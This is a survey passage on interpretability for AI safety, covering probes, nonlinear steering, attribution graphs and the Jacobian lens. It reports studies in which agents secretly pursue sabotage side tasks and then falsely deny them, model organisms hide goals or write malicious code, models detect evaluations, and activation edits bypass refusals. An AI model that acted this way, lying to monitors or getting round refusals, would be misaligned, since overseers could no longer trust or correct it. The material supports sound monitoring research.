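*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of probes on deception. The researchers collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know to be false because it contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation. They trained four types of probe on nine open models and tested them on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks for AI agents. In half of the runs, the agent also had instructions to do a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything unrequested, and the probes judged whether a "no" was a lie.

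On most of the larger models, the four probes were within 0.05 AUROC of each other. The exception was Kimi K3:

| Probe | What it reads | Parameters | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token, six layers separately | 43,000 | 0.89 |
| Neural network | Last token, six layers separately | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| Covariance | Last exchange, six layers together | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
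| Small transformer | Last exchange, six layers together | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

The covariance probe, which is related to the quadratic probe, measures how pairs of features vary together from token to token. The transformer probe uses attention across tokens and layers.

Only the comparison between the top two rows isolates the effect of a nonlinear readout, because those probes read the same activations. On Kimi K3 that effect is 0.05. The remaining 0.04 could come from reading more tokens, combining the layers, or the design of the probe. The number of parameters doesn't explain it, since the neural network has twice as many as the covariance probe. The baselines may be undertrained here too, as Hollinsworth and colleagues expect higher learning rates would have improved both the linear probe and the neural network.

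Flexibility made less difference in some of the researchers' other tests. One test was to detect false answers that models developed in China gave to politically sensitive questions. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. In another test, the transformer probe had a median AUROC of 0.908 at detecting when eight model organisms falsely denied a hidden goal. The median was 0.913 for a simpler method, which was to ask the model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no".

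With little training data, extra flexibility can make a probe worse. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples and tested them on four different kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge of a dangerous subject. On Mistral Small 3.1 24B, a quadratic probe averaged 0.42, below logistic regression's 0.47. On Gemma 2 27B, the quadratic probe did better, averaging 0.54 against 0.49. All four scores are close to what guessing would achieve, so neither probe is useful here.

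In the same study, the linear probes' scores depended heavily on their training examples. In one version, the researchers asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and trained a linear probe on the activation at that point. The probe averaged 0.41 on Mistral. When they instead trained the same kind of probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half, it averaged 0.93. On Gemma, the average rose from 0.50 to 0.77. The second training method is unrealistic because developers will rarely have examples of exactly the lies a model will tell. But the higher scores show that the activations contained the information, mostly in a form a linear probe could read, and that the original training examples had led the probe to learn the wrong direction.

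Several simple probes, each for a different kind of deception, may work better than one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 linear probes and finds that the design of the system prompt explains 70.6% of the variation in their performance, more than the training data, the layer or the way of combining tokens. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while picking the best probe for each type of deception with hindsight improved it by 0.108. Hollinsworth and colleagues take the opposite approach and train one expressive probe on as many kinds of falsehood as possible. Their results on SHADE-Arena were still improving at about 153,000 transcripts, so a single detector may work better than the smaller studies imply.

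### New topics and surface cues

If a flexible probe does better only because it fits quirks of its training set, its advantage should disappear on new data. The evidence for polynomial probes is mixed. On Qwen3, the gain nearly vanished on the WildGuardMix test set. Oldfield and colleagues also tested their Gemma 3 probes on other datasets. On ToxicChat, which contains real user messages, F1 was 46.3 for the linear probe and 57.7 for the polynomial. The polynomial caught more of the toxic messages (82% against 79%) and wrongly flagged fewer of the others (8.0% against 12.5%), so the choice of threshold alone doesn't explain the gain. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the gain was smaller, from 66.3 to 69.0. Both gains were measured at one layer of one model, and the datasets define harm differently, which lowers every probe's score.

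Probes in general are prone to learning patterns that accompany the behaviour they are meant to detect, rather than the behaviour itself. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for harmful requests relied on trigger words and on the phrasing of instructions. In one set of tests, they identified over 99% of the original harmful requests, but accuracy fell to between 18% and 37% on "cleaned" versions that controlled for such patterns. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* reports a similar weakness in probes applied to prompts designed to defeat refusal. Both linear and nonlinear probes accurately separated successful attacks from failed ones, but they transferred poorly to types of attack missing from their training data.

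Linear probes can also learn shortcuts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) trained logistic regression probes to tell test prompts from ordinary use. When benchmark questions appeared in a deployment context, the probes still labelled over 94% of them as tests, at every layer, because they had learned the format of benchmark questions. Training the same type of probe on paired examples that separated format from context corrected this. A nonlinear probe trained on the original examples could have used the same shortcut. Control tasks, which train a probe on arbitrary labels, measure how much it can memorise, but they would not reveal this kind of shortcut.

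Other results on evaluation awareness come from linear probes. The best probe of Nguyen and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.829 on Llama 3.3 70B, well above the 0.598 they got by counting special characters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses ten linear probes to predict when a model organism will output a marker of evaluation awareness. The best had a median of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Another scored 0.931 on one benchmark but below 0.5 on a second. These scores leave room for improvement, but they don't show whether a nonlinear probe would do better. It probably wouldn't if the difficulty lies in the training examples.

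Another approach changes the model's input instead of the probe. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds an instruction to classify the input, then reads the model's activations. This made harmful and harmless inputs easier to separate across datasets, even when the instruction used meaningless labels. The method works with linear, neural-network and attention probes.

### Running costs

Saving compute is rarely a reason to prefer a linear probe. On Gemma 3 27B, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters and the fifth-power polynomial has 1.38 million. The model has 27 billion and uses nearly all of them for every token, whereas the polynomial runs once per prompt and takes about 0.005% of the compute the model uses on a single token. Stopping the polynomial early therefore saves very little compute overall, even though it saves a large share of the polynomial's own.

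Savings matter much more when the alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads every prompt. The Gemini researchers estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as such a monitor. They also tested a system where a probe classifies the clear cases and passes the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This system made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars are too wide to be sure which is more accurate.

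For detecting sabotage by agents, a probe may be more accurate, as well as cheaper, than a language model that reads the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of innocent steps, which could still mean many false alarms in a busy deployment. With Qwen3.5 397B as the agent, the covariance probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3 did. Kimi K3 could see the agent's actions but not its reasoning, so the probe might not beat a monitor that reads both.

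## Can behaviour be changed more reliably by nonlinear edits?

Nonlinear edits outperform ordinary steering vectors in most published tests on tone, debating style and multiple-choice answers. For reasoning and truthfulness, the best results come from a method that steers in a fixed direction and varies only the strength. Success with either approach is weak evidence about how a model normally produces a behaviour, because an edit can work through parts of the model that ordinary text never activates.

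### Why a straight push can fail

Suppose a model stores a concept as a position on a circle of radius 1, and a researcher wants to move an activation a quarter turn, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Adding the steering vector (−1, 1) at full strength does this. At half strength, it moves the activation to (0.5, 0.5), which is only about 0.71 from the centre and therefore inside the circle, where the model's own activations never lie. Rotating the activation halfway along the arc would instead move it to about (0.71, 0.71), which is still on the circle.

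The vector to add also depends on where the activation starts. On the earlier circle of seasons, a quarter turn moves (x, y) to (−y, x), which requires adding (−x − y, x − y), so no single vector worked for every season.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved and straight edits on the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between two days, either along the curve or along a straight line. The model's answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but probability jumped between days that are not neighbours along the line. They also measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those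 the model produces without intervention. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the deviation was smaller along the curve by an average factor of 2.8.

Both routes end at the same average, so this advantage concerns only the values in between. For weekdays, those values may mean little, since Gupta and colleagues found that the model treats the days more like separate states. But a steering vector of fixed strength will often stop short of its target or overshoot it, so the model's behaviour at those points matters. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they studied simple concepts whose values appear directly as the next word, and that nobody has yet shown the same for refusal or persuasion.

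### Returning to the normal range

A researcher can also keep the straight push and correct the result afterwards. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) describes rescaling each steered activation to its original length. On the circle, this moves (0.5, 0.5) to (0.71, 0.71), which is on the arc. Rescaling would not work for a curve whose points lie at different distances from the origin.

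In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) learned the normal range of activations from data. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on one billion activations. After adding an ordinary steering vector, they added noise and had the diffusion model remove it, which pulled the activation towards the kind the language model usually produces. For the same steering effect, this repair made the text more fluent when steering with sentiment, sparse autoencoder and persona vectors. With one persona vector, a push of strength 3 with the repair gave text as fluent as a push of strength 2 without it. Fluency was only 34 out of 100 in both cases, so strong steering still did a lot of damage.

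Pushing activations outside their normal range does not always cause harm. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers pull disturbed activations back to natural ones, and that steering works when it pushes an activation far enough that it does not return to where it started. If so, the jumps that Wurgaft and colleagues saw could be part of how steering normally works.

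Fixed vectors also fail for a reason that a better fixed vector can correct. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures how sensitive behaviour is to small changes in the steering vector. Along the most sensitive directions, steering moved behaviour the wrong way in 53% to 100% of cases. Removing those directions from the usual difference-of-means vector improved the steering of open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested. A nonlinear method that outperforms the usual vector therefore may not outperform the best linear one.

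### Following a classifier's gradient

K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Linear Steering*, starts by training a small neural network to recognise several styles from an activation. While the language model writes, the method computes a loss L, the classifier's average score for the styles to avoid minus its average score for the styles to encourage. It then changes the activation to

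h′ = h − α∇L(h)

The gradient ∇L(h) is the direction in which a small change to h raises the loss L fastest, so subtracting it lowers L. The method can repeat this from the new point, with smaller steps each time. If the classifier were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere, so each step would add a fixed vector.

In the earlier example with two features on one axis, feature B was present at −2 and 2 and absent at −1 and 1, so no fixed vector could switch it on from both sides. A nonlinear edit can do this by following the gradient of a classifier that squares the position x. The gradient is 2x, so a step up it with α = 0.5 adds x to the position, which moves 1 to 2 and −1 to −2. But it also moves 2 to 4, outside the normal range, so a nonlinear edit needs careful tuning too.

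Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on questions a model can answer in different tones, such as casual or expert, and debate questions it can argue in ten rhetorical styles. The table shows how much each method raised the probability that a separate classifier, applied to the final layer, assigned to the target styles. Each pair lists the difference-of-means vector first and K-Steering second.

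| Task and model | One style | Two styles | Three styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, OLMo 2 7B | 0.11 / 0.37 | 0.13 / 0.21 | 0.04 / 0.09 |
| Tone, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.07 |
| Tone, Mistral 7B | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| Debate, OLMo 2 7B | 0.43 / 0.56 | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.04 / 0.09 |
| Debate, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 / 0.56 | 0.07 / 0.25 | 0.08 / 0.09 |

K-Steering is ahead in 14 of 15 comparisons. Its lead is smallest when three styles are combined, although the method was designed to combine styles. The classifier used for the scores in the table also has the same design as the one used for steering, which may favour K-Steering. When the researchers used a language model to judge text from the combinations with the largest gaps, K-Steering won in 10 of 15 cases.

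Nonlinear edits seem to reduce fluency only slightly. Oozeer and colleagues set each method to the greatest strength at which a language model still rated the text as coherent, so the table compares methods at a similar level of coherence. On 171 general-knowledge questions, K-Steering left accuracy unchanged, while the difference-of-means vectors lowered it by up to 4.5 percentage points. However, repeating the edit with large steps quickly made the text incoherent.

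The results were closer in other versions of the test. When the researchers edited every layer instead of one, neither method was clearly better. For removing a style, a related gradient method beat its linear counterpart on six of the ten debate styles but on none of the six tones. K-Steering also takes several orders of magnitude more computation than adding a vector. This is still small compared with the language model's own computation, but searching for a good combination of step size and number of steps takes a lot of computation.

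### Adjusting the strength to the context

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, by Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), keeps a fixed direction d but computes the strength of the push from the activation:

h′ = h + (c·h + b)d

The vector c and the number b are learned separately for each layer. On the single axis, setting c = 1, b = 0 and d = 1 doubles the position, as the gradient step did. So this simpler edit can also switch feature B on from both sides. It can't make the quarter turn on the circle, because that requires pushes in different directions.

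For most tasks, Hsu and colleagues found d from 200 labelled prompts. They then learned c and b from ten example completions, leaving the model unchanged. They compared the result with a fixed-strength push along the same directions, on four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on step-by-step reasoning and from 58.5% to 79.5% on truthful question answering. Simpler changes showed little or no benefit, with accuracy rising from 86% to 87.5% for positive sentiment and falling from about 82% to 77% for ornate vocabulary. A constant push may be enough for a change that applies to the whole text.

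Varying the strength may not explain the whole gain. The fixed-strength method used one strength for all layers, while the contextual method learned a separate rule for each layer. Hsu and colleagues also tested a method that adapts the steering to the input but shares one overall strength across layers, and it did about as well as fixed-strength steering.

The researchers checked for side effects by steering the models towards three behaviours, one at a time, including step-by-step reasoning, and testing each steered model on all 11 tasks. This is a broader check than a fluency score, since fluent text can still be wrong. General instruction-following suffered little, but some narrower skills got considerably worse. The contextual method was among the least damaging and avoided the severe losses that fine-tuning sometimes caused.

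### Mapping, editing and mapping back

Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, gives a general formula for edits made in a different set of coordinates:

h′ = f⁻¹(f(h) + αe)

The function f converts the activation to new coordinates, e picks out the coordinate to change, and f⁻¹ converts the result back. On the circle, f could give a point's distance from the centre and its angle. Adding 90° to the angle then moves any starting point a quarter turn, and a smaller α moves it only part of the way along that arc. If f is linear, the formula reduces to adding a fixed vector. The intermediate form could also be text, if one model describes an activation in words and another turns the edited description back into an activation.

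In a real model nobody knows the right f in advance, so Kim trains a neural network that is invertible by design to serve as f. Kim tested the method only on bypassing refusals in two models. The nonlinear edit worked about as well as linear edits and made a much smaller total change to the activations. A linear f trained the same way nearly always failed.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried a related edit on other behaviours. They map the activation into coordinates built from products of two or three of its entries, add the difference between two group means there, and map the result back. The inverse is only approximate, so they also add back the part of the original activation that the mapping loses.

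The top four rows of the table show how many percentage points each method added to the probability of choosing the target answer. The bottom four show how many points each method added to a language model's score for the trait, out of 100. Corrigibility means willingness to accept correction.

| Behaviour | Phi 3.5 mini, linear | Phi 3.5 mini, nonlinear | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Llama 3.2 1B, nonlinear |
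|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

The nonlinear edit beats the linear one in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but in only three of the eight on open-ended text. Its largest lead is on corrigibility in Phi, a model in which the linear edit barely affected any of the four choices. A better layer or strength for the linear edit might have narrowed the gap. The scores also don't measure fluency, so they can't show whether the stronger effects made the text less readable.

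### Controlling a model and testing an explanation

A developer who wants a more truthful model can judge an edit by its results and side effects, but a researcher testing an explanation also needs to know that the edit works through the mechanism the model ordinarily uses.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that an edit to one part of a model can change a behaviour even when the behaviour isn't specifically located there. They used linear probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention layers. Ordinary steering at these heads made the model's answers more truthful and worked much better than steering at random heads, so truthfulness seemed to be located there. They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. At the chosen heads, it worked about as well as fine-tuning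 the model, but it often worked just as well at the random ones. When they edited single heads, five of 24 picked at random did as well as the full set, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

These trained edits pushed along a learned direction with a strength that depended on the activation, much like contextual steering. Similarly, when Hsu and colleagues replaced their concept directions with random ones, contextual steering on Qwen2.5 7B averaged 72.4% across the 11 tasks, compared with 65.1% for fixed-strength steering along the real concept directions. If the rule for setting the strength is flexible enough, steering can work along a direction that doesn't represent the concept.

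An edit can also produce the predicted answer through the wrong mechanism. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push activations outside their normal range. Even swapping one coordinate can do this. If normal activations lie on a circle of radius 1, for example, combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. They call such a departure harmless if later layers ignore it, and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway that the model doesn't use on natural inputs.

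In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off showed which edits had relied on them. On a task that involved choosing between "he" and "she", edits trained on the altered models achieved 81% to 100% of their successes mainly through the planted pathways, for three of the four pathway types.

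Keeping edits near natural activations did not prevent this. On the same task, successful edits that relied on the pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than other successful edits, so using distance from natural activations to identify them worked worse than chance. Methods that follow a curve or repair a steered activation may therefore improve fluency without making the edit better evidence for an explanation.

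The trained edits in that study were linear, so linear methods can have this problem too. But a nonlinear map has more ways to find such a route, which matters even more when researchers use it as an alignment map. Kim interprets the success of the nonlinear edit as evidence of a nonlinear feature in the model. The linear map failed and the nonlinear edit works best in the middle layers, which both give this interpretation some support, but neither result rules out a hidden pathway.

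It is unclear how common such pathways are in unaltered models. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful edits in unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on individual neurons acting outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5 7B, they barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. About 30% of the edits that still changed whether a verb was singular or plural depended on such activity.

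## Can the computation behind a behaviour be traced step by step?

For some short prompts, researchers can trace much of the computation that leads from a question to a model's answer, and check parts of it by intervention. A probe only shows that information is present, and an edit may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so neither method provides such a trace. But most tracing is done on a simplified substitute for the model, which may not compute its answers in the same way.

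### Replacing a layer with readable features

MLP layers are the hardest part of a transformer to trace. Each contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the layer's output. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is often hard to interpret.

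A *transcoder* is a sparse, more readable network trained to imitate what the layer computes. Whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces its own input, a transcoder takes the layer's input, x, and predicts the layer's output, so it describes the step between them. Each of its features has an activity

aᵢ = eᵢ·x if this exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise

and its prediction is

ŷ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

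The vector eᵢ determines what the feature responds to, and dᵢ is what the feature adds to the output. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the real output, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can add to the output of its own MLP layer and every later one. This shortens explanations. When a model had to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at the first layer.

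Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Their transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active. When they replaced all of the small model's MLP layers with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same about half the time. They excluded tokens that the model got wrong or that were easy to predict from this test.

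### Building an attribution graph

The transcoder handles the MLP layers, but attention and normalisation are nonlinear too. An attention head computes a weight for each earlier token, then copies in a weighted sum of information from those tokens. Computing the weights is nonlinear, but the copying is linear once the weights are fixed. Normalisation divides an activation by a measure of its size, and this division is also linear once the divisor is fixed.

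To build an *attribution graph*, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on one prompt, record its attention weights and divisors, and hold them fixed. Every direct connection between two features is then linear, and the contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

contribution = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activity of s. The number wₛₜ measures how strongly the vector that s adds, after passing through the fixed attention and normalisation steps, matches the direction to which t responds. Adding up all the contributions to t gives its total input, before the threshold.

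The transcoder's imitation is imperfect, so the researchers calculate what it misses at each layer and token and add this back as a constant, which they call an error node. With these nodes, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two work the same way. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph shows how much the missing part affects later features but not what produced it.

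Suppose a feature that makes the model decline to answer switches on when its total input exceeds 0. It receives 3 from features for the question's format and 0.5 from an error node. A feature for familiar names has an activity of 2 and a weight of −2, so it contributes −4. The total is −0.5, and the declining feature stays off. If the name is unfamiliar and the other inputs are unchanged, the total is 3.5 and the declining feature switches on.

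A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the share of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. They then label the remaining features and group those with similar roles. They do the grouping by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

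The resulting graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing features in the original model. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. When the researchers inverted the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit but kept the same estimate. By the same pattern, inverting the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The tests support the claim that a separate path computes the last digit, but they don't confirm every detail of how it works.

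### Why a model invents facts

In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to examine why the model sometimes invents facts. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name.

In the graphs, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this group. The name Michael Jordan activates these features, which switch off the default, and other features supply "basketball". Michael Batkin is an unfamiliar name, so nothing suppresses the default and the model declines to answer.

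The researchers tested this on the Batkin question by activating the features for familiar names or suppressing the "can't answer" features. Either change made the model reply fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

This circuit could also misfire without intervention, because the model can recognise a name without being able to recall the fact in question. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default. In the numerical example, the −4 depends only on the name, so the declining feature would stay off whether or not the model could recall the answer.

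The Batkin experiment shows that switching off the default is enough to make the model invent an answer. The researchers hypothesise that ordinary invented facts also arise this way, but the experiment doesn't show how many do.

Other researchers found evidence for a similar mechanism using sparse autoencoders. They identified directions for known and unknown entities, and pushing a chat model's activations along them made it refuse questions about known entities or invent details about unknown ones. They trained the autoencoders on the base model, before chat training, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. Pushing along these directions also disrupted the attention heads that carry an entity's attributes to the last token, an effect that an attribution graph with fixed attention would miss.

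### What the graphs leave out

The graphs leave out how attention is computed, and this matters in other cases too. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the small model correctly continued with "DAG", but the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of the features that produce them.

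Error nodes can also leave much of the computation unexplained. In one example graph for the small model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back through features to the words of the prompt, compared with 37% when using ordinary transcoders instead of cross-layer ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, nearly twice the small model's 11.5%, so graphs of larger models may leave more unexplained.

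Each graph also covers only one prompt. That suits investigating a single incident, such as a model misreporting a tool's result, but it doesn't establish how the model behaves in general. Researchers can instead calculate fixed connections between features from their vectors, without a prompt. But many of the strongest connections link features that are never active together, so they have no effect. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on two-digit addition, most connections made sense. Few behaviours have such a clear boundary, though.

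A more basic problem is that the transcoder may compute the right output in a different way from the MLP layer. Suppose the layer has one neuron that outputs 1 when x is present and another that outputs 1 when y is present. If x and y nearly always occur together, a transcoder can replace both neurons with a single feature that outputs 2 when both are present. Its output is right on nearly all the training data, but the graph shows a single step, "x and y together", which the model doesn't have. Removing x exposes the difference, because the MLP layer still outputs 1 but the transcoder outputs 0.

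Something similar may have happened in the Copenhagen example. The ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, but the cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the model does work that way, the shorter, cross-layer explanation is less faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that even networks with random weights can yield plausible-looking explanations, so readable features aren't enough to show that an explanation is faithful.

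Researchers can use interventions to estimate roughly how far to trust the graphs. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the small model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. When they made the same changes in the substitute and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for individual links than for a long chain of them, unless researchers test the chain directly.

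Other groups have rebuilt the method for open models. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, one public software library supports Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. These are much smaller than the models that raise most safety concerns.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which finds the directions in each layer that tend to push the model towards saying particular words, either immediately or later in the text. The method doesn't depend on a single prompt or a substitute network.

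The method starts with derivatives, which measure the effect of a very small change. Suppose that nudging an activation along one direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 on one prompt and by 1 on another, an average of 2. A second direction raises the score by 4 on the first prompt and lowers it by 4 on the second, an average of 0. The first direction generally tends to produce the word, while the effect of the second depends entirely on the context.

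In a real model, the derivatives of every entry of the final activation with respect to every entry of h form a table called a Jacobian. The researchers average it:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

The average covers a thousand prompts, each position where the change could be made, and the effects at that position and all later ones. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words.

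The logit lens that Billa used is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J is the identity matrix. The Jacobian lens corrects for the average rotation that later layers apply, so it gives readable results at earlier layers than the logit lens. It is still linear, although it comes from derivatives of a nonlinear computation.

The researchers used the lens directions to insert and swap concepts. They inserted a concept by ordinary steering along its direction. To swap two concepts, they exchanged the activation's coordinates along the two directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if the directions are perpendicular and an activation has coordinates of 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant", the swap changes them to 1 and 5.

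The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap might have worked only because the "spider" direction contained some of the "8" direction. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the middle step took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model represents the animal first and uses it to work out the number.

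One swap can also affect many kinds of question. Exchanging "France" for "China" made the model answer with China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, this kind of swap worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 at double strength. Most of the failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens, especially numbers.

In the insertion experiment, the researchers told the model that a thought might have been implanted in its activations and asked what it noticed. The model named the inserted concept in most trials. When the researchers inserted "lightning" as the model read the question, it mentioned lightning only at the point where it had to report the thought. The inserted direction therefore makes a word available without forcing the model to say it immediately.

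The lens misses most of an activation. The researchers built a vector for each concept from prompts about it and split the vector into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part contained 6% to 7% of the variance. When the model had to name something it was thinking of, swapping the lens part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped.

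But the remainder matters for other tasks. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for an author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The character counting that Gurnee and colleagues studied showed a similar pattern. The count didn't appear in the lens while the model was breaking lines, and swapping numbers didn't move the breaks. When the researchers asked for the count, it did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

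A safety researcher therefore can't treat a concept's absence from the lens as evidence that the model isn't using it. A deceptive habit that runs as automatically as line breaking might not show up. Concepts that do appear can be informative. In a model organism trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". It has also shown "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, and removing the directions for such concepts sometimes brought out hidden harmful behaviour.

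The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how concepts are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. In about the first third of the layers, its output is mostly unreadable.

### A return to single neurons

Several results from 2026 suggest that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. Researchers developed transcoders because neurons seemed too confusing to study directly. If neurons can be studied directly, researchers could trace the model's own parts and avoid the risk that a transcoder works differently from the part it replaces.

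Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3 32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that about another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated responses develop from one another during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Part of the evidence comes from an image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, at least 99% were. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

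A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea on Qwen3.6 35B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP networks, called experts. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. From these descriptions, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the test used random text for comparison, which is easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects.

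*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but the neuron pushes towards "John" in both cases because the program is called John the Ripper. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap interpret these contributions with the Jacobian lens, so the result may be less reliable for concepts that have no single-word name.

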